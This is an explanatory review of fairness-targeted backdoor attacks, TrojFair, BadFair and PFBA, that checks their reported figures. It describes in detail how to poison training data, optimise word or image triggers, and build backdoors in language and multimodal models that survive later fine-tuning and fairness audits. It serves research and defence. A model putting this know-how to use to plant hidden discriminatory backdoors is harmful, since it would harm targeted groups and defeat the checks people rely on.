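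Under the same assumptions, the ResNet-18 must have classified between 11% and 17% of female faces correctly when the trigger was present, nearly all of them children. Adding the 49.63-point gap gives an accuracy between 61% and 67% for male faces, the non-target group, compared with about 72% without the trigger. This loss of 4 to 11 points is noticeable, although Zheng and colleagues write that the attack does no significant harm to other groups.

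On ISIC, accuracy outside the target group probably fell by a similar amount despite the low NT-ASR, which does not count mistakes that land in other classes. If almost no patient under 20 in the data has squamous cell carcinoma, the poisoned ResNet-18 classified at most about 11% of them correctly when the trigger was present, and its accuracy for older patients was at most 77%. Its accuracy on all clean images was 86.37%. So unless the under-20s make up a large part of the data, accuracy for older patients fell by roughly ten points or more, although the network put only 4.28% of them in the target class.

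This arithmetic also casts doubt on one of the strongest results in the paper. When the trigger is a pattern blended into the whole image instead of a patch, Zheng and colleagues report a T-ASR of 97.82% and a triggered gap of 69.13 points on FairFace. At least 12% of triggered female faces must then be correctly classified children, so accuracy for triggered male faces must be at least 81%. But accuracy on clean faces was only 71.66%, with a gap of less than a point between the groups. It would be very surprising if the trigger improved age estimates for male faces by ten points, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

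### Smaller doses and unfamiliar networks

The results above are for a poisoning ratio of 15%, or about 13,000 altered photographs in FairFace's standard training set of 86,744. At 1%, or about 870 photographs, the attack still produced a triggered gap of 28.75 points and a T-ASR of 87.55%.

However, the lower poisoning ratio made the trigger less selective. NT-ASR was 40.87%, and by the reasoning above, accuracy for triggered male faces must have fallen by at least 15 points. As the ratio rose, NT-ASR fell and the gap on triggered images grew, to 35.05 points at 5% and 44.48 at 10%. Doubling the ratio from 15% to 30% added only 1.17 points to the gap.

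Under the threat model, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, so using ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim is the attacker's best case. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained three other networks on data poisoned with the same trigger. The triggered gap was 44.03 points for ResNet-34, 45.08 for VGG16 and 44.42 for VGG19, and T-ASR stayed above 93%. NT-ASR rose to between 29% and 31%, so a trigger optimised for a different network affected more of the non-target group. These gaps exceed the 38.69 points that the unoptimised trigger reached on ResNet-18, which suggests that some of the benefit of optimisation carries over, although the paper gives no unoptimised results for the other three networks. All four networks are convolutional, so the test does not show whether a trigger optimised on one of them would work on a vision transformer.

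A successful attack can weaken when the model is trained further. Luo and Shu adapted TrojFair to a model that takes both images and text, and two rounds of further training reduced the gap between groups on skin images with the trigger from 64.30 points to about 9 or 10.

### Who places the trigger?

Zheng and colleagues explain how the trigger gets into the training data, but not how it gets into the images that the trained model classifies. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that pixel patterns and physical triggers both require the attacker to act when the model is used, by changing either the digital image or the scene in front of the camera.

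TrojFair's trigger harms the person in the picture, so nobody in the target group would knowingly add it. In many other backdoor scenarios, the person who carries the trigger benefits from it, like an intruder whose sunglasses make a face-recognition system mistake him for an employee.

An attacker who chose victims one by one and marked only their images would have little use for a group-conditional trigger. The attacker could spare everyone else by leaving their images unmarked. An ordinary backdoor also has a slightly higher success rate in the target group, and it needs neither anti-poisoning nor a surrogate.

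A backdoor that targets only one group helps an attacker who can mark everyone's input but cannot easily sort people into groups. Hospitals are an example because they often store scans in a central archive. *CT-GAN* (2019) maps a hospital's imaging network and identifies several points where an intruder could alter every scan, and others that give access to only some. *Jekyll* (2021) recounts a penetration test in which the CT-GAN team compromised a hospital's archive with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. An intruder with access to every scan could use simple software to stamp the same patch on each one, and the poisoned classifier would single out the group.

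However, an intruder with that much access may not need a backdoor. CT-GAN and Jekyll can forge medical images, for instance by adding or removing signs of disease. To discriminate with them, the intruder would have to determine each patient's group and generate a convincing forgery for each victim. With a backdoor, the intruder only has to add one fixed patch, and the lesion stays unaltered. But a backdoor requires two intrusions, one into the training data and one into the stream of images, and it has no effect on a doctor who looks at the image without the classifier.

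A trigger that does not affect most people also attracts less attention. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) argues that a physical trigger that works on everyone is of little use, because ordinary people who happen to wear the object could set off the backdoor and report it. With a group-conditional trigger, most people outside the target group would notice nothing, and someone who tried to reproduce a victim's complaint could fail because they were not in that group. The trigger is also harder to reconstruct from the model. A detector that Zheng and colleagues adapted for this purpose did little better than guessing.

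Zheng and colleagues tested only digital triggers, always with the patch in the bottom right of the image. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that attacks with such fixed triggers become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that in training, as easily happens with a real sticker. Real objects can work as triggers, but in the face-recognition experiments of *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), attackers had to poison 15% to 25% of the training data to make them highly effective. Poisoning 1% was enough for a measurable effect in TrojFair, but it may therefore be too little with physical triggers.

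Finally, an attacker could choose a trigger that occurs naturally, so nobody has to add it. *FIDA* (2026), which uses facial features as triggers, warns that glasses, lip colour or facial hair might activate the backdoor in people who know nothing about it, but its experiments do not measure how often this happens. Combined with TrojFair's labelling, such a trigger could make a classifier misclassify women who wear a certain kind of glasses but work normally for men who wear them. But the glasses would also appear in ordinary test photographs, and the more common they are, the more likely a routine comparison between groups is to expose the backdoor.

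## BadFair: the same attack on text classifiers

In November 2024, Xue and colleagues published BadFair, which applies the attack to text. It keeps TrojFair's three steps (target-group poisoning, anti-poisoning and optimising the trigger on a surrogate model). As in TrojFair, the attacker alters part of a dataset without knowing which model the victim will train on it. Text doesn't show a person's face or skin, so the network has to infer the group from what the text is about. The trigger is a few words added to the text.

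### Toxic comments that pass a filter

The motivating example is a moderation filter that sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic. The target group is comments about Jewish people, and the target class is non-toxic. When a toxic comment about Jewish people contains the trigger words, the filter lets it through, but it still blocks most toxic comments about other people that contain them. Xue and colleagues name comments about Muslims as the other group in their threat model but compare Jewish with non-Jewish comments in their diagram, so the non-target group in the experiments is unclear.

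In TrojFair, the victim is the person whose photograph the classifier gets wrong. In BadFair, the classifier judges a comment, and the victims are the people the comment mentions, while the writer of a toxic comment gains from the mistake. A comment belongs to the target group because of whom it mentions, so the group includes an antisemite's comment about Jews but not a Jewish user's comment about football. The experiments therefore do not test whether a filter serves Jewish users worse than others. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) make the same distinction in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They study how systems rate sentences that mention a man or a woman, not how accurate those systems are on text that men and women write.

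Even "about Jewish people" describes the comments loosely. They come from Jigsaw, a dataset named after the Google unit that released it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues labeled the groups by asking crowd workers which identities each comment referred to, as described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) warns that a toxic comment with such a label mentions the group but need not attack it.

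Filters that haven't been tampered with tend to make the opposite mistake, flagging harmless comments about a group as toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) found that all the models it compared were prone to this. Borkan and colleagues list Jewish people among the groups most affected.

In BadFair, the writer of the toxic comment adds the trigger, a simpler arrangement than in TrojFair. An ordinary backdoor would let the same comment through, so the group condition mainly helps to conceal the attack.

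### Choosing the words

An attacker can adjust the pixels of an image trigger by tiny amounts, but can't do the same with text, because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). BadFair therefore borrows a search method from *HotFlip* (2017), which looks for small edits that make a text classifier fail.

The attacker starts with a handmade trigger and trains the surrogate on the poisoned data. The search then picks one token of the trigger at random, uses the gradient to estimate how each replacement would change the loss, swaps in the most promising one, and repeats. The estimate takes a single backward pass, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, whereas computing the changes exactly would require a separate run for every candidate. As in TrojFair, the loss is lower when the model predicts the target class for triggered texts from the target group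 and the true label for texts from other groups.

Optimising the trigger widened the triggered gap by about 20 points here, compared with 11 in TrojFair's test on faces. On Jigsaw, with the language model RoBERTa as the victim, target-group poisoning alone produced a gap of 1.5 points, because the model classified 97.6% of the target group's triggered comments and 97.4% of other triggered comments as non-toxic. Anti-poisoning raised the gap to 25.6 points but cut T-ASR to 79.5%. The optimised trigger then raised T-ASR to 91.1% and the gap to 45.5 points.

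### Comparison with two older attacks

Xue and colleagues compared BadFair with a fairness attack that uses no trigger, which they call SBPA, and with RIPPLES, a backdoor attack that ignores groups. All three attacks used the Jigsaw dataset, a RoBERTa model and a poisoning ratio of 15%. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | T-ASR | NT-ASR | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
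| None | 89.3% | 2.67 | – | – | – |
| SBPA | 71.2% | 75.8 | – | – | – |
| RIPPLES | 88.7% | 3.87 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.15 | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 |

Only BadFair combines a small clean gap with a large triggered gap.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced SBPA in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). The attacker adds mislabelled examples from one subgroup to the training data, so that the model fails on that subgroup and works normally for everyone else. According to the text of the BadFair paper, SBPA lowered clean accuracy by 16.3%, but the figures in its table give a loss of 18.1 points. The attack may not have harmed other groups. If comments about Jewish people make up just under a quarter of the test set, a 76-point drop for them alone would account for the whole loss.

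The clean gap of 75.8 points is surprisingly large. If the attacker relabels 15% of the comments about Jewish people, at least 85% of the toxic ones should, on average, keep the correct label, so "toxic" remains the best guess for such a comment. Jagielski and colleagues, who attacked BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on film reviews, needed far more mislabelled data relative to the subgroup's size and did less damage. Adding half as many mislabelled reviews as the subgroup contained raised the error rate in the five worst-hit subgroups by 3.5 points on average. Adding twice as many as the subgroup contained raised it by 30.3 points, while accuracy outside the subgroup fell by less than one point.

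Xue and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that SBPA succeeds only about 26% of the time, even at a ratio of 50%. Perhaps the 15% in the comparison refers to a different base, such as the whole training set. The bias would be visible either way, but its size is uncertain.

The RIPPLES baseline also differs from the original. In the original paper, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned a language model's weights before release so that the backdoor survived when users fine-tuned the model for their own task. They used rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers because common words would set off the backdoor by accident. One of their tests was getting offensive posts past a filter.

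BadFair describes RIPPLES only as adding triggers to training texts from all groups and relabelling them, which is ordinary data poisoning. The paper also reports a "vanilla" attack of this kind with exactly the same T-ASR, NT-ASR and triggered gap as RIPPLES, but a clean gap of 1.96 points instead of 3.87. The two rows probably describe the same backdoor, and the comparison shows what happens when an attacker ignores groups, but it is little evidence about the special technique of Kurita and colleagues.

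### Three datasets and three models

BadFair also worked on two other tasks and two other models: XLNet, which is similar in size to RoBERTa, and the much larger Llama-3-8B. In the dataset the paper calls Twitter, the target group is sentences about women and the target class is negative sentiment. In AgNews, a collection of news articles on four topics, the target group is articles about Asia and the target class is sports. Arrows go from the unpoisoned model's result to the poisoned model's. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

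| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | T-ASR | NT-ASR | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 89.3 → 88.4 | 2.67 → 3.15 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| Jigsaw, XLNet | 91.0 → 89.5 | 2.11 → 3.09 | 92.3 | 19.7 | 46.3 |
| Jigsaw, Llama-3-8B | 91.5 → 91.2 | 1.97 → 2.11 | 95.6 | 22.0 | 42.8 |
| Twitter, RoBERTa | 86.9 → 85.7 | 3.18 → 4.02 | 78.4 | 27.1 | 49.1 |
| Twitter, XLNet | 89.2 → 88.9 | 2.25 → 2.41 | 80.3 | 26.8 | 51.3 |
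| Twitter, Llama-3-8B | 90.7 → 89.3 | 2.06 → 2.38 | 84.1 | 24.3 | 55.9 |
| AgNews, RoBERTa | 89.8 → 87.2 | 0.51 → 1.21 | 95.5 | 13.6 | 78.6 |
| AgNews, XLNet | 90.6 → 89.9 | 0.22 → 0.93 | 94.7 | 11.5 | 79.3 |
| AgNews, Llama-3-8B | 90.7 → 90.1 | 0.32 → 0.88 | 95.3 | 9.2 | 76.5 |

The clean gap rose by less than one point in each of the nine cases, while the triggered gap ranged from 42.8 to 79.3 points. The paper's text gives the minimum as 45.5, which omits the result for Llama-3-8B on Jigsaw. The averages in the text also slightly understate the attack's performance. According to the table, the mean T-ASR is 89.7% rather than 88.7%, clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 points rather than 1.2, and the clean gap grew by an average of 0.54 points rather than 0.65.

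The Llama results cover a narrower case than the others. Because of the model's size, Xue and colleagues trained only its classification head, the small final part that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a label. The poisoned data never changed the language model itself. Evidently, a poisoned head can detect both the trigger and the group from a representation that the attacker did not influence. These results don't show whether the attack works as well when a victim fine-tunes all of a large model.

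The largest gaps come from AgNews, the task least related to discrimination, where the harm is that the classifier labels an article about Asia as sports. A list of keywords determines which articles count as being about Asia. It includes countries and politicians, but also "Red Square", "Kyoto Protocol" and "G20 Summit".

### How toxic is the test set?

The triggered gap on Jigsaw depends heavily on how many test comments are toxic. A filter that passes every comment about Jewish people still classifies the harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy for this group cannot fall far below the share of harmless comments. A triggered gap of 45.5 points therefore requires well over a third of the test comments about Jewish people to be toxic, and SBPA's clean gap of 75.8 points would require about three quarters or more.

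Real comments are much less toxic. Borkan and colleagues count 8% toxic comments in the whole dataset and 28% among those that mention gay people, the highest share they list. A filter that passed every comment in the full dataset would therefore be 92% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the unpoisoned RoBERTa. The test set of 9,732 comments must have a different mix, but BadFair does not explain how they were selected. Duchêne and colleagues, whose benchmark the paper cites, discarded 90% of the harmless comments from their training data to balance the classes, but kept the natural mix for testing.

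On a real comment page, the gap would probably be much smaller. Suppose that 15% of the comments in each group are toxic, and that the trigger lets through 91.1% of the toxic ones about Jewish people and 21.8% of the other toxic ones but has no effect on harmless comments. The triggered gap is then 0.15 × 69.3, or about 10 points, even though nine in ten toxic comments about Jewish people get through when they contain the trigger. For a filter, the share of toxic comments that pass is more informative than the gap. Kurita and colleagues measure success this way, counting only inputs that do not already belong in the target class. BadFair's printed formula for T-ASR also counts harmless comments that the filter correctly passes.

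The Twitter data raise a similar problem. Xue and colleagues cite the Equity Evaluation Corpus by Kiritchenko and Mohammad for these data, but the corpus contains no tweets. It has 8,640 sentences, such as "My daughter feels devastated", built from 11 templates with a name or noun phrase that indicates gender. Nearly all the sentences contain one of 40 emotion words, split equally among anger, fear, sadness and joy. About three quarters are therefore negative, and a model that called every sentence about women negative would usually be right. Gaps of 49 to 56 points with the trigger present do not fit this mix of sentences.

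The clean accuracy of 87% to 91% is also low for such simple sentences. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), each sentence's construction determines its emotion category, so a short word list should be enough to classify it. The dataset in the experiment may contain other material or use other labels.

### Longer triggers and sentence structure

The main experiments on Jigsaw used a three-token trigger. Increasing the trigger length from one token to five raised the triggered gap from 21.0 to 52.3 points and T-ASR from 75.6% to 96.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. A longer trigger increases the number of token combinations to search. It is also easier for a moderator to notice, though the experiments do not measure this.

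A trigger can also be a sentence structure instead of particular words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method, HiddenKiller, in which a paraphrasing model rewrites each sentence to begin with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. "The crowd left after the match" might become "When the match ended, the crowd left." Researchers still test new defences against both kinds of trigger, for instance in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

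With a syntactic trigger, BadFair's triggered gap on Jigsaw was 20.8 points, less than half of the 45.5 points with a word trigger. T-ASR fell to 79.3% and NT-ASR rose to 32.2%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the token search, which cannot optimise a sentence structure. Another of their results supports this explanation, because the word trigger reached only 25.6 points without optimisation. The switch from words to sentence structure therefore accounts for about 5 of the 25 points between the two triggers.

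### Smaller doses, other networks and edited text

At a poisoning ratio of 15%, the attacker alters about 27,000 of Jigsaw's 180,487 training comments. At 1%, or about 1,800 comments, T-ASR was still 82.2%, but NT-ASR was 42.3% and the triggered gap was only 22.6 points. The gap rose to 49.4 points at 5%, fell to 45.5 at 15% and rose to 59.8 at 30%. The dip at 15% is odd because T-ASR and NT-ASR moved steadily further apart as the poisoning ratio increased. Each figure is an average of five runs with no measure of spread, so the dip could be noise.

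The headline result on Jigsaw also assumes that the attacker guessed the victim's architecture, since RoBERTa was both surrogate and victim. The triggered gap on RoBERTa was 35.2 points when the attacker optimised the trigger on XLNet, and 37.8 points when the attacker used DeBERTa, another language model. The paper describes this as an average increase of 36.6%, but that is roughly the average gap itself. The increase over the handmade trigger was about 11 points. A gap of 35 to 38 points is the more realistic estimate for an attacker who does not know the victim's model.

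Word triggers may also depend on their exact wording. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tested this for a related attack in which the trigger names the group. They added "He is a strong actor" to film reviews and labelled the reviews negative. With at least 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack could succeed every time on the original wording. When a program paraphrased the triggered test sentences, the success rate on a set of short reviews was only about 30% for BERT and 40% for RoBERTa. BadFair's triggers might be even less robust to paraphrasing, because its search selects tokens for their effect on the loss rather than their meaning, so a paraphrase would probably not preserve them.

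Further training weakens BadFair as much as it weakens TrojFair. When Luo and Shu ran the same test on an adapted version of BadFair, using skin images, two rounds of further training cut the gap with the trigger present from 55.65 points to between 5.9 and 7.3, depending on the training method.

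## PFBA: a fairness backdoor that survives further training

TrojFair and BadFair assume that the victim trains a model only once. Many developers instead download a trained model and train it further on their own data, which can accidentally weaken a backdoor. In August 2026, Luo and Shu published the Persistent Fairness Backdoor Attack (PFBA), designed to survive such training. It targets multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text.

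In Luo and Shu's main experiment, PFBA still produced a gap of about 30 points between women and men on triggered skin images after two rounds of further training. The gaps for TrojFair and BadFair dropped to about 10 points or less. The evidence that PFBA is also hard to notice is weaker, because the released model had a gap of more than 8 points on clean images and Luo and Shu give no figures for an unpoisoned model.

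### From poisoned data to a poisoned checkpoint

PFBA's attacker trains the whole model and uploads the checkpoint, the file that contains its weights, to a public repository such as Hugging Face. The attacker in TrojFair and BadFair only alters data, while PFBA's attacker chooses the data, the architecture and the loss, and can therefore shape the model's internal representations directly. Kurita and colleagues had already attacked released language models in a similar way, but their attack did not distinguish between groups.

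After the attacker releases the model, users train it further on private data, with a method and schedule the attacker neither controls nor knows. Luo and Shu assume only that the attacker can guess the users' field. For instance, the provider of a medical model can expect hospitals to train it on clinical images.

According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users merge into a base model, often after only a quick check.

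### Further training as an accidental defence

Continual learning means training a model on one task after another, usually without access to the earlier data. Neural networks tend to get worse at earlier tasks as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network can lose a backdoor in the same way, because clean data contains no triggers to reinforce it.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how well a backdoor that made small language models refuse to answer survived further training. In LLaMA3.2-1B, a trigger of rare tokens caused refusals 87% of the time at first. The rate fell to 4% after training on clean film reviews, the task they had poisoned, and to 2% after a further round that added programming and mathematics.

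The training method matters, however. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, freezes the original weights W and learns a correction ΔW, built from two much smaller matrices:

new weights = W + sΔW

Here, s is a fixed scaling factor. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 18 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. After LoRA training on clean data, the backdoors still worked at least 84% of the time in all 18 combinations, and almost always in most of them. Full fine-tuning brought the rate below 50% in eight.

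For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that LoRA overrides the backdoor once s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

The last fraction compares σ_W and σ_Δ, the largest singular values of W and ΔW, which measure how strongly each matrix can amplify an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the target class. ρ_eff measures how much the correction supports the right answer minus how much it responds to the trigger, and it must be positive. In the language models examined, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_W, so ordinary LoRA training rarely reached the threshold.

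Further training only partly removes other backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that reveals a model's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news task.

### Three losses inside the model

PFBA starts from the objective in the first section, which rewards the attacker's answer for triggered inputs from the target group and correct answers for everything else. This objective constrains only the model's answers. Luo and Shu argue that a backdoor trained this way depends on shallow decision boundaries, which later training overwrites first. They therefore add three losses on the hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes at a chosen intermediate layer.

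Let h be the hidden state for a clean input and h′ the hidden state for the same input with the trigger. The cosine similarity cos(a, b) is 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

- Anchoring, averaged over the non-target group: L_anchor = 1 − cos(h, h′)
- Repulsion, averaged over the target group: L_repel = max(0, cos(h, h′))
- Clustering, averaged over the target group: L_cluster = 1 − cos(h′, μ), where μ is the mean of h′ for the target-group inputs in the current training batch

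The anchoring loss is zero when the trigger leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged, so the model should treat a triggered input from the non-target group like a clean one. The repulsion loss moves the hidden states of triggered target-group inputs away from the region where the model would answer correctly, and stops once h and h′ are at right angles. The clustering loss gathers these hidden states. Luo and Shu reason that scattered states would drift apart during later training, while a tight cluster would move as a unit.

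The total loss adds these three losses to the original objective with equal weight. Luo and Shu justify this by saying that each new loss lies between 0 and 1, although 1 − cos can reach 2.

### Rehearsing the user's training

A trigger that works on today's weights may fail once they change. The attacker therefore imitates future users, with data from the same field divided into several proxy tasks:

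1. Train the model on the first proxy task with the total loss.
2. Fine-tune it on clean data from the next task, as a user would. Then freeze the model and adjust the trigger until it works on the changed weights. Repeat this for the remaining tasks.
3. Plant the backdoor again with the final trigger, and release the model.

In the experiments, the attacker went through the proxy tasks twice. Each simulated update consisted of 10 passes over clean data, followed by 100 passes to adjust the trigger. Luo and Shu expect this to favour triggers that rely on features useful for many tasks, because later training is less likely to change those features.

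The trigger combines text added to the question with a pattern that covers the whole image and changes each pixel value by up to 48 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Researchers had already made ordinary backdoors persistent, and PFBA adds the group condition. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, built two backdoors that survived several continual-learning algorithms. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* also uses proxy tasks. It optimises one trigger to work on every state a stand-in model passes through while learning those tasks.

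### What survived on skin images

The main experiment used the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. The target group was women and the target class was melanoma. Luo and Shu divided the images by body site into three sets, one for planting the backdoor and two for later training, and poisoned 10% of the training data. They adapted TrojFair and BadFair to the same setting.

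The table shows accuracy on triggered images, for women and then men, with the triggered gap in brackets. The later training used plain LoRA.

| Attack | At release | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFBA | 11.31% / 60.47% (49.16) | 60.62% / 90.67% (30.04) | 62.34% / 93.23% (30.90) |
| TrojFair | 10.12% / 74.42% (64.30) | 70.47% / 86.67% (16.20) | 84.42% / 93.23% (8.82) |
| BadFair | 12.45% / 68.10% (55.65) | 78.90% / 88.40% (9.50) | 86.10% / 92.50% (6.40) |

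PFBA had the smallest gap at release and the largest after two rounds. Luo and Shu also tried O-LoRA and SEFE, two methods meant to reduce forgetting. Across all three methods, the final gap was 27.55 to 32.95 points for PFBA, 8.82 to 10.12 for TrojFair and 5.90 to 7.30 for BadFair.

PFBA did weaken, and nearly all of the loss came in the first round. At release, its trigger lowered accuracy for women by 73 points compared with clean images. After two rounds of LoRA, the drop was 34 points. The trigger also became more selective, because the drop for men shrank from 15 points to 2.

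The percentages for PFBA and TrojFair are consistent with small test sets that change at each stage: 168 women and 258 men at release, 193 and 150 after one round, and 77 and 133 after two. In the last set, the LoRA-trained PFBA model classified 48 of the 77 triggered women correctly and the TrojFair model 65, while both classified 124 of the 133 men correctly. The difference of 17 women is unlikely to be chance, though it may come from a single training run. Each set shows different body sites, so the images may explain part of the change over time. BadFair's percentages mostly don't correspond to whole numbers of people. They could be averages over several runs, but Luo and Shu do not say so.

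Forgetting took a different form on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the target group was men and the target class was cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Further training reduced PFBA's gap from 22.73 points to between 13.67 and 15.25, and TrojFair's from 34.10 to between 0.97 and 7.66. TrojFair's backdoor lost most of its bias against men, but its trigger still lowered accuracy for both groups. After two rounds of LoRA, the trigger cut men's accuracy from 57.38% to 29.05% and women's from 55.86% to 34.75%.

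The group condition may therefore be more fragile than the link between the trigger and a wrong answer. This would help explain why LoRA weakened TrojFair and BadFair but left Luong and Chen's ordinary backdoors almost intact. How the researchers planted the backdoors may also matter. Luong and Chen used full fine-tuning, whereas Luo and Shu used LoRA throughout, so Luo and Shu's backdoors may have been no stronger than the later corrections.

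Luo and Shu did not test whether PFBA survives full fine-tuning. That test would matter most, because full fine-tuning removed ordinary backdoors more often.

### Which part of PFBA makes it last?

Luo and Shu removed each component in turn and measured the triggered gap on HAM10000 after two rounds of LoRA. The gap was 30.90 points with both components, 24.24 without the losses on hidden states, and 18.41 without the simulated training. Both components seem to help, with the simulation contributing more.

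The shape of the trigger made an even larger difference. When Luo and Shu replaced the full-image pattern with a square patch, the gap was only 9.47 points, and with a pattern along the border it was 11.21. PFBA with a patch therefore lasted hardly better than TrojFair, which had a gap of 8.82. The original TrojFair mostly uses a patch, but Luo and Shu do not specify which trigger they gave the adapted version. If it was a patch, much of PFBA's advantage may come from spreading the trigger across the image. A test with the full-image pattern and neither of the two components would help settle this, but they do not report one.

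Luo and Shu call the pattern a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning a single pattern that makes a model misclassify many images. Such patterns can also fool models that nobody has tampered with. They do not show how an unpoisoned LLaVA responds to the final trigger, so some of the remaining effect may not depend on the backdoor.

### Other models and datasets

PFBA behaved very differently in two smaller models. The next table compares all three models on HAM10000 after two rounds of LoRA. Luo and Shu do not report separate accuracies for women and men in Qwen and DeepSeek, but these can be calculated from the overall accuracy, the gap and the size of the test set.

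| Model | Women, clean → triggered | Men, clean → triggered | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 96.1% → 62.3% | 95.5% → 93.2% | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.4% → 0% | 51.9% → 16.5% | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 87.0% → 3.9% | 77.4% → 73.7% | 69.8 |

The intended effect is clearest in DeepSeek, where the trigger makes the model wrong about nearly every woman and lowers accuracy for men by about 4 points. In Qwen, the trigger also removes most of the correct answers for men, so its effect there depends little on gender. Luo and Shu nevertheless cite a plot of Qwen's hidden states, in which triggered images of men mix with clean ones, as confirmation that the trigger leaves men unaffected.

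DeepSeek's gap was only 12.03 points at release, when the trigger cut women's accuracy from 77.4% to 24.4% and men's from 63.6% to 36.4%. During later training, accuracy with the trigger present recovered for men but fell further for women. Training on clean data would not normally strengthen a backdoor this way.

The change of test images could explain part of this. The later training data may also have been poisoned. Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the data "at each stage", which, read literally, includes the users' rounds. Their threat model rules this out, and the decline of TrojFair and BadFair suggests that those rounds were clean, but the wording leaves some doubt.

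On CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Furth and colleagues also used, the target group was women and the target class was "other". After two rounds, the gap was about 26 to 27 points for LLaVA, 22 to 23 for DeepSeek and 10 to 12 for Qwen. It was larger than at release for all three models.

The attack carried over poorly to new patients. Luo and Shu trained it on HAM10000 and tested it on HIBA, a set of skin images from Argentina. With the trigger, the gap was 4.75 to 6.77 points for LLaVA and 5.75 to 12.35 points for DeepSeek. Luo and Shu don't report the gap on HIBA without the trigger, so differences of this size may have existed anyway.

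### Why replaying old data can strengthen a backdoor

Experience replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Luo and Shu report that it did not remove PFBA's backdoor. With replay, the attack's success rate among women stayed above 98%, and the triggered gap on HAM10000 reached 71.29 points after two rounds. They attribute this to replay preserving whatever the model learned earlier, including the features the trigger relies on.

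Cui and colleagues offer cleaner evidence for this mechanism. Their attack, P-Trojan, chooses trigger tokens so that training on clean reviews changes the model in much the same direction as training on poisoned ones. Further training on clean reviews therefore also reinforces the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack worked 67% of the time after training on programming and mathematics alone, and 100% of the time when they mixed in clean reviews. Accuracy on reviews also rose, from 81% to 88%. However, mixing in clean reviews doesn't preserve every backdoor. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the success rate of the rare-token trigger fell from 4% to 2% in a round of training that also included clean reviews.

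Luo and Shu's replay figures conflict with their main results. They compare a gap of 71.29 points with replay to gaps of 58 to 69 points for the three LoRA methods, but in their main table they report gaps of 27.55 to 32.95 points for those methods on the same model and dataset. If the main table is right, replay more than doubled the gap.

The replay results may instead belong to DeepSeek. A gap of 71.29 points corresponds to 3 of 77 women and 100 of 133 men, which is nearly identical to DeepSeek's result with LoRA. Clean accuracy with replay was 70.55% after the first round, far below LLaVA's accuracy of about 93% with the LoRA methods but above DeepSeek's 63% to 65%. Luo and Shu also write in a caption that replay improved performance on clean inputs, which would be true for DeepSeek but not for LLaVA. If this guess is correct, replay widened the gap by less than two points.

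Luo and Shu also do not make clear which images the users replayed. They blame the low accuracy after the first round on the mixture of stored and new images, so the store must already have held images from the stage when the attacker planted the backdoor. Real users would not have the attacker's data. If the store included some of the poisoned images, replay repeated the poisoning.

### The clean gap at release

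Luo and Shu require the accuracy gap between groups to be close to zero on clean images. They emphasise that it was below 1.5 points on HAM10000, but they measured this on LLaVA after two rounds of further training. At release, the model correctly classified 83.93% of clean images of women, the target group, and 75.58% of those of men, a gap of 8.35 points.

By the PFBA paper's own standard, a fairness audit would notice the backdoored model's clean gap at release. The paper reports that a triggered gap of 5.7 points remained after fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons, and describes this as more than a fairness audit would typically tolerate. It cites no source for that limit, but the clean gap at release exceeds it too, as do the clean gaps of the paper's versions of TrojFair (9.27 points) and BadFair (8.30 points).

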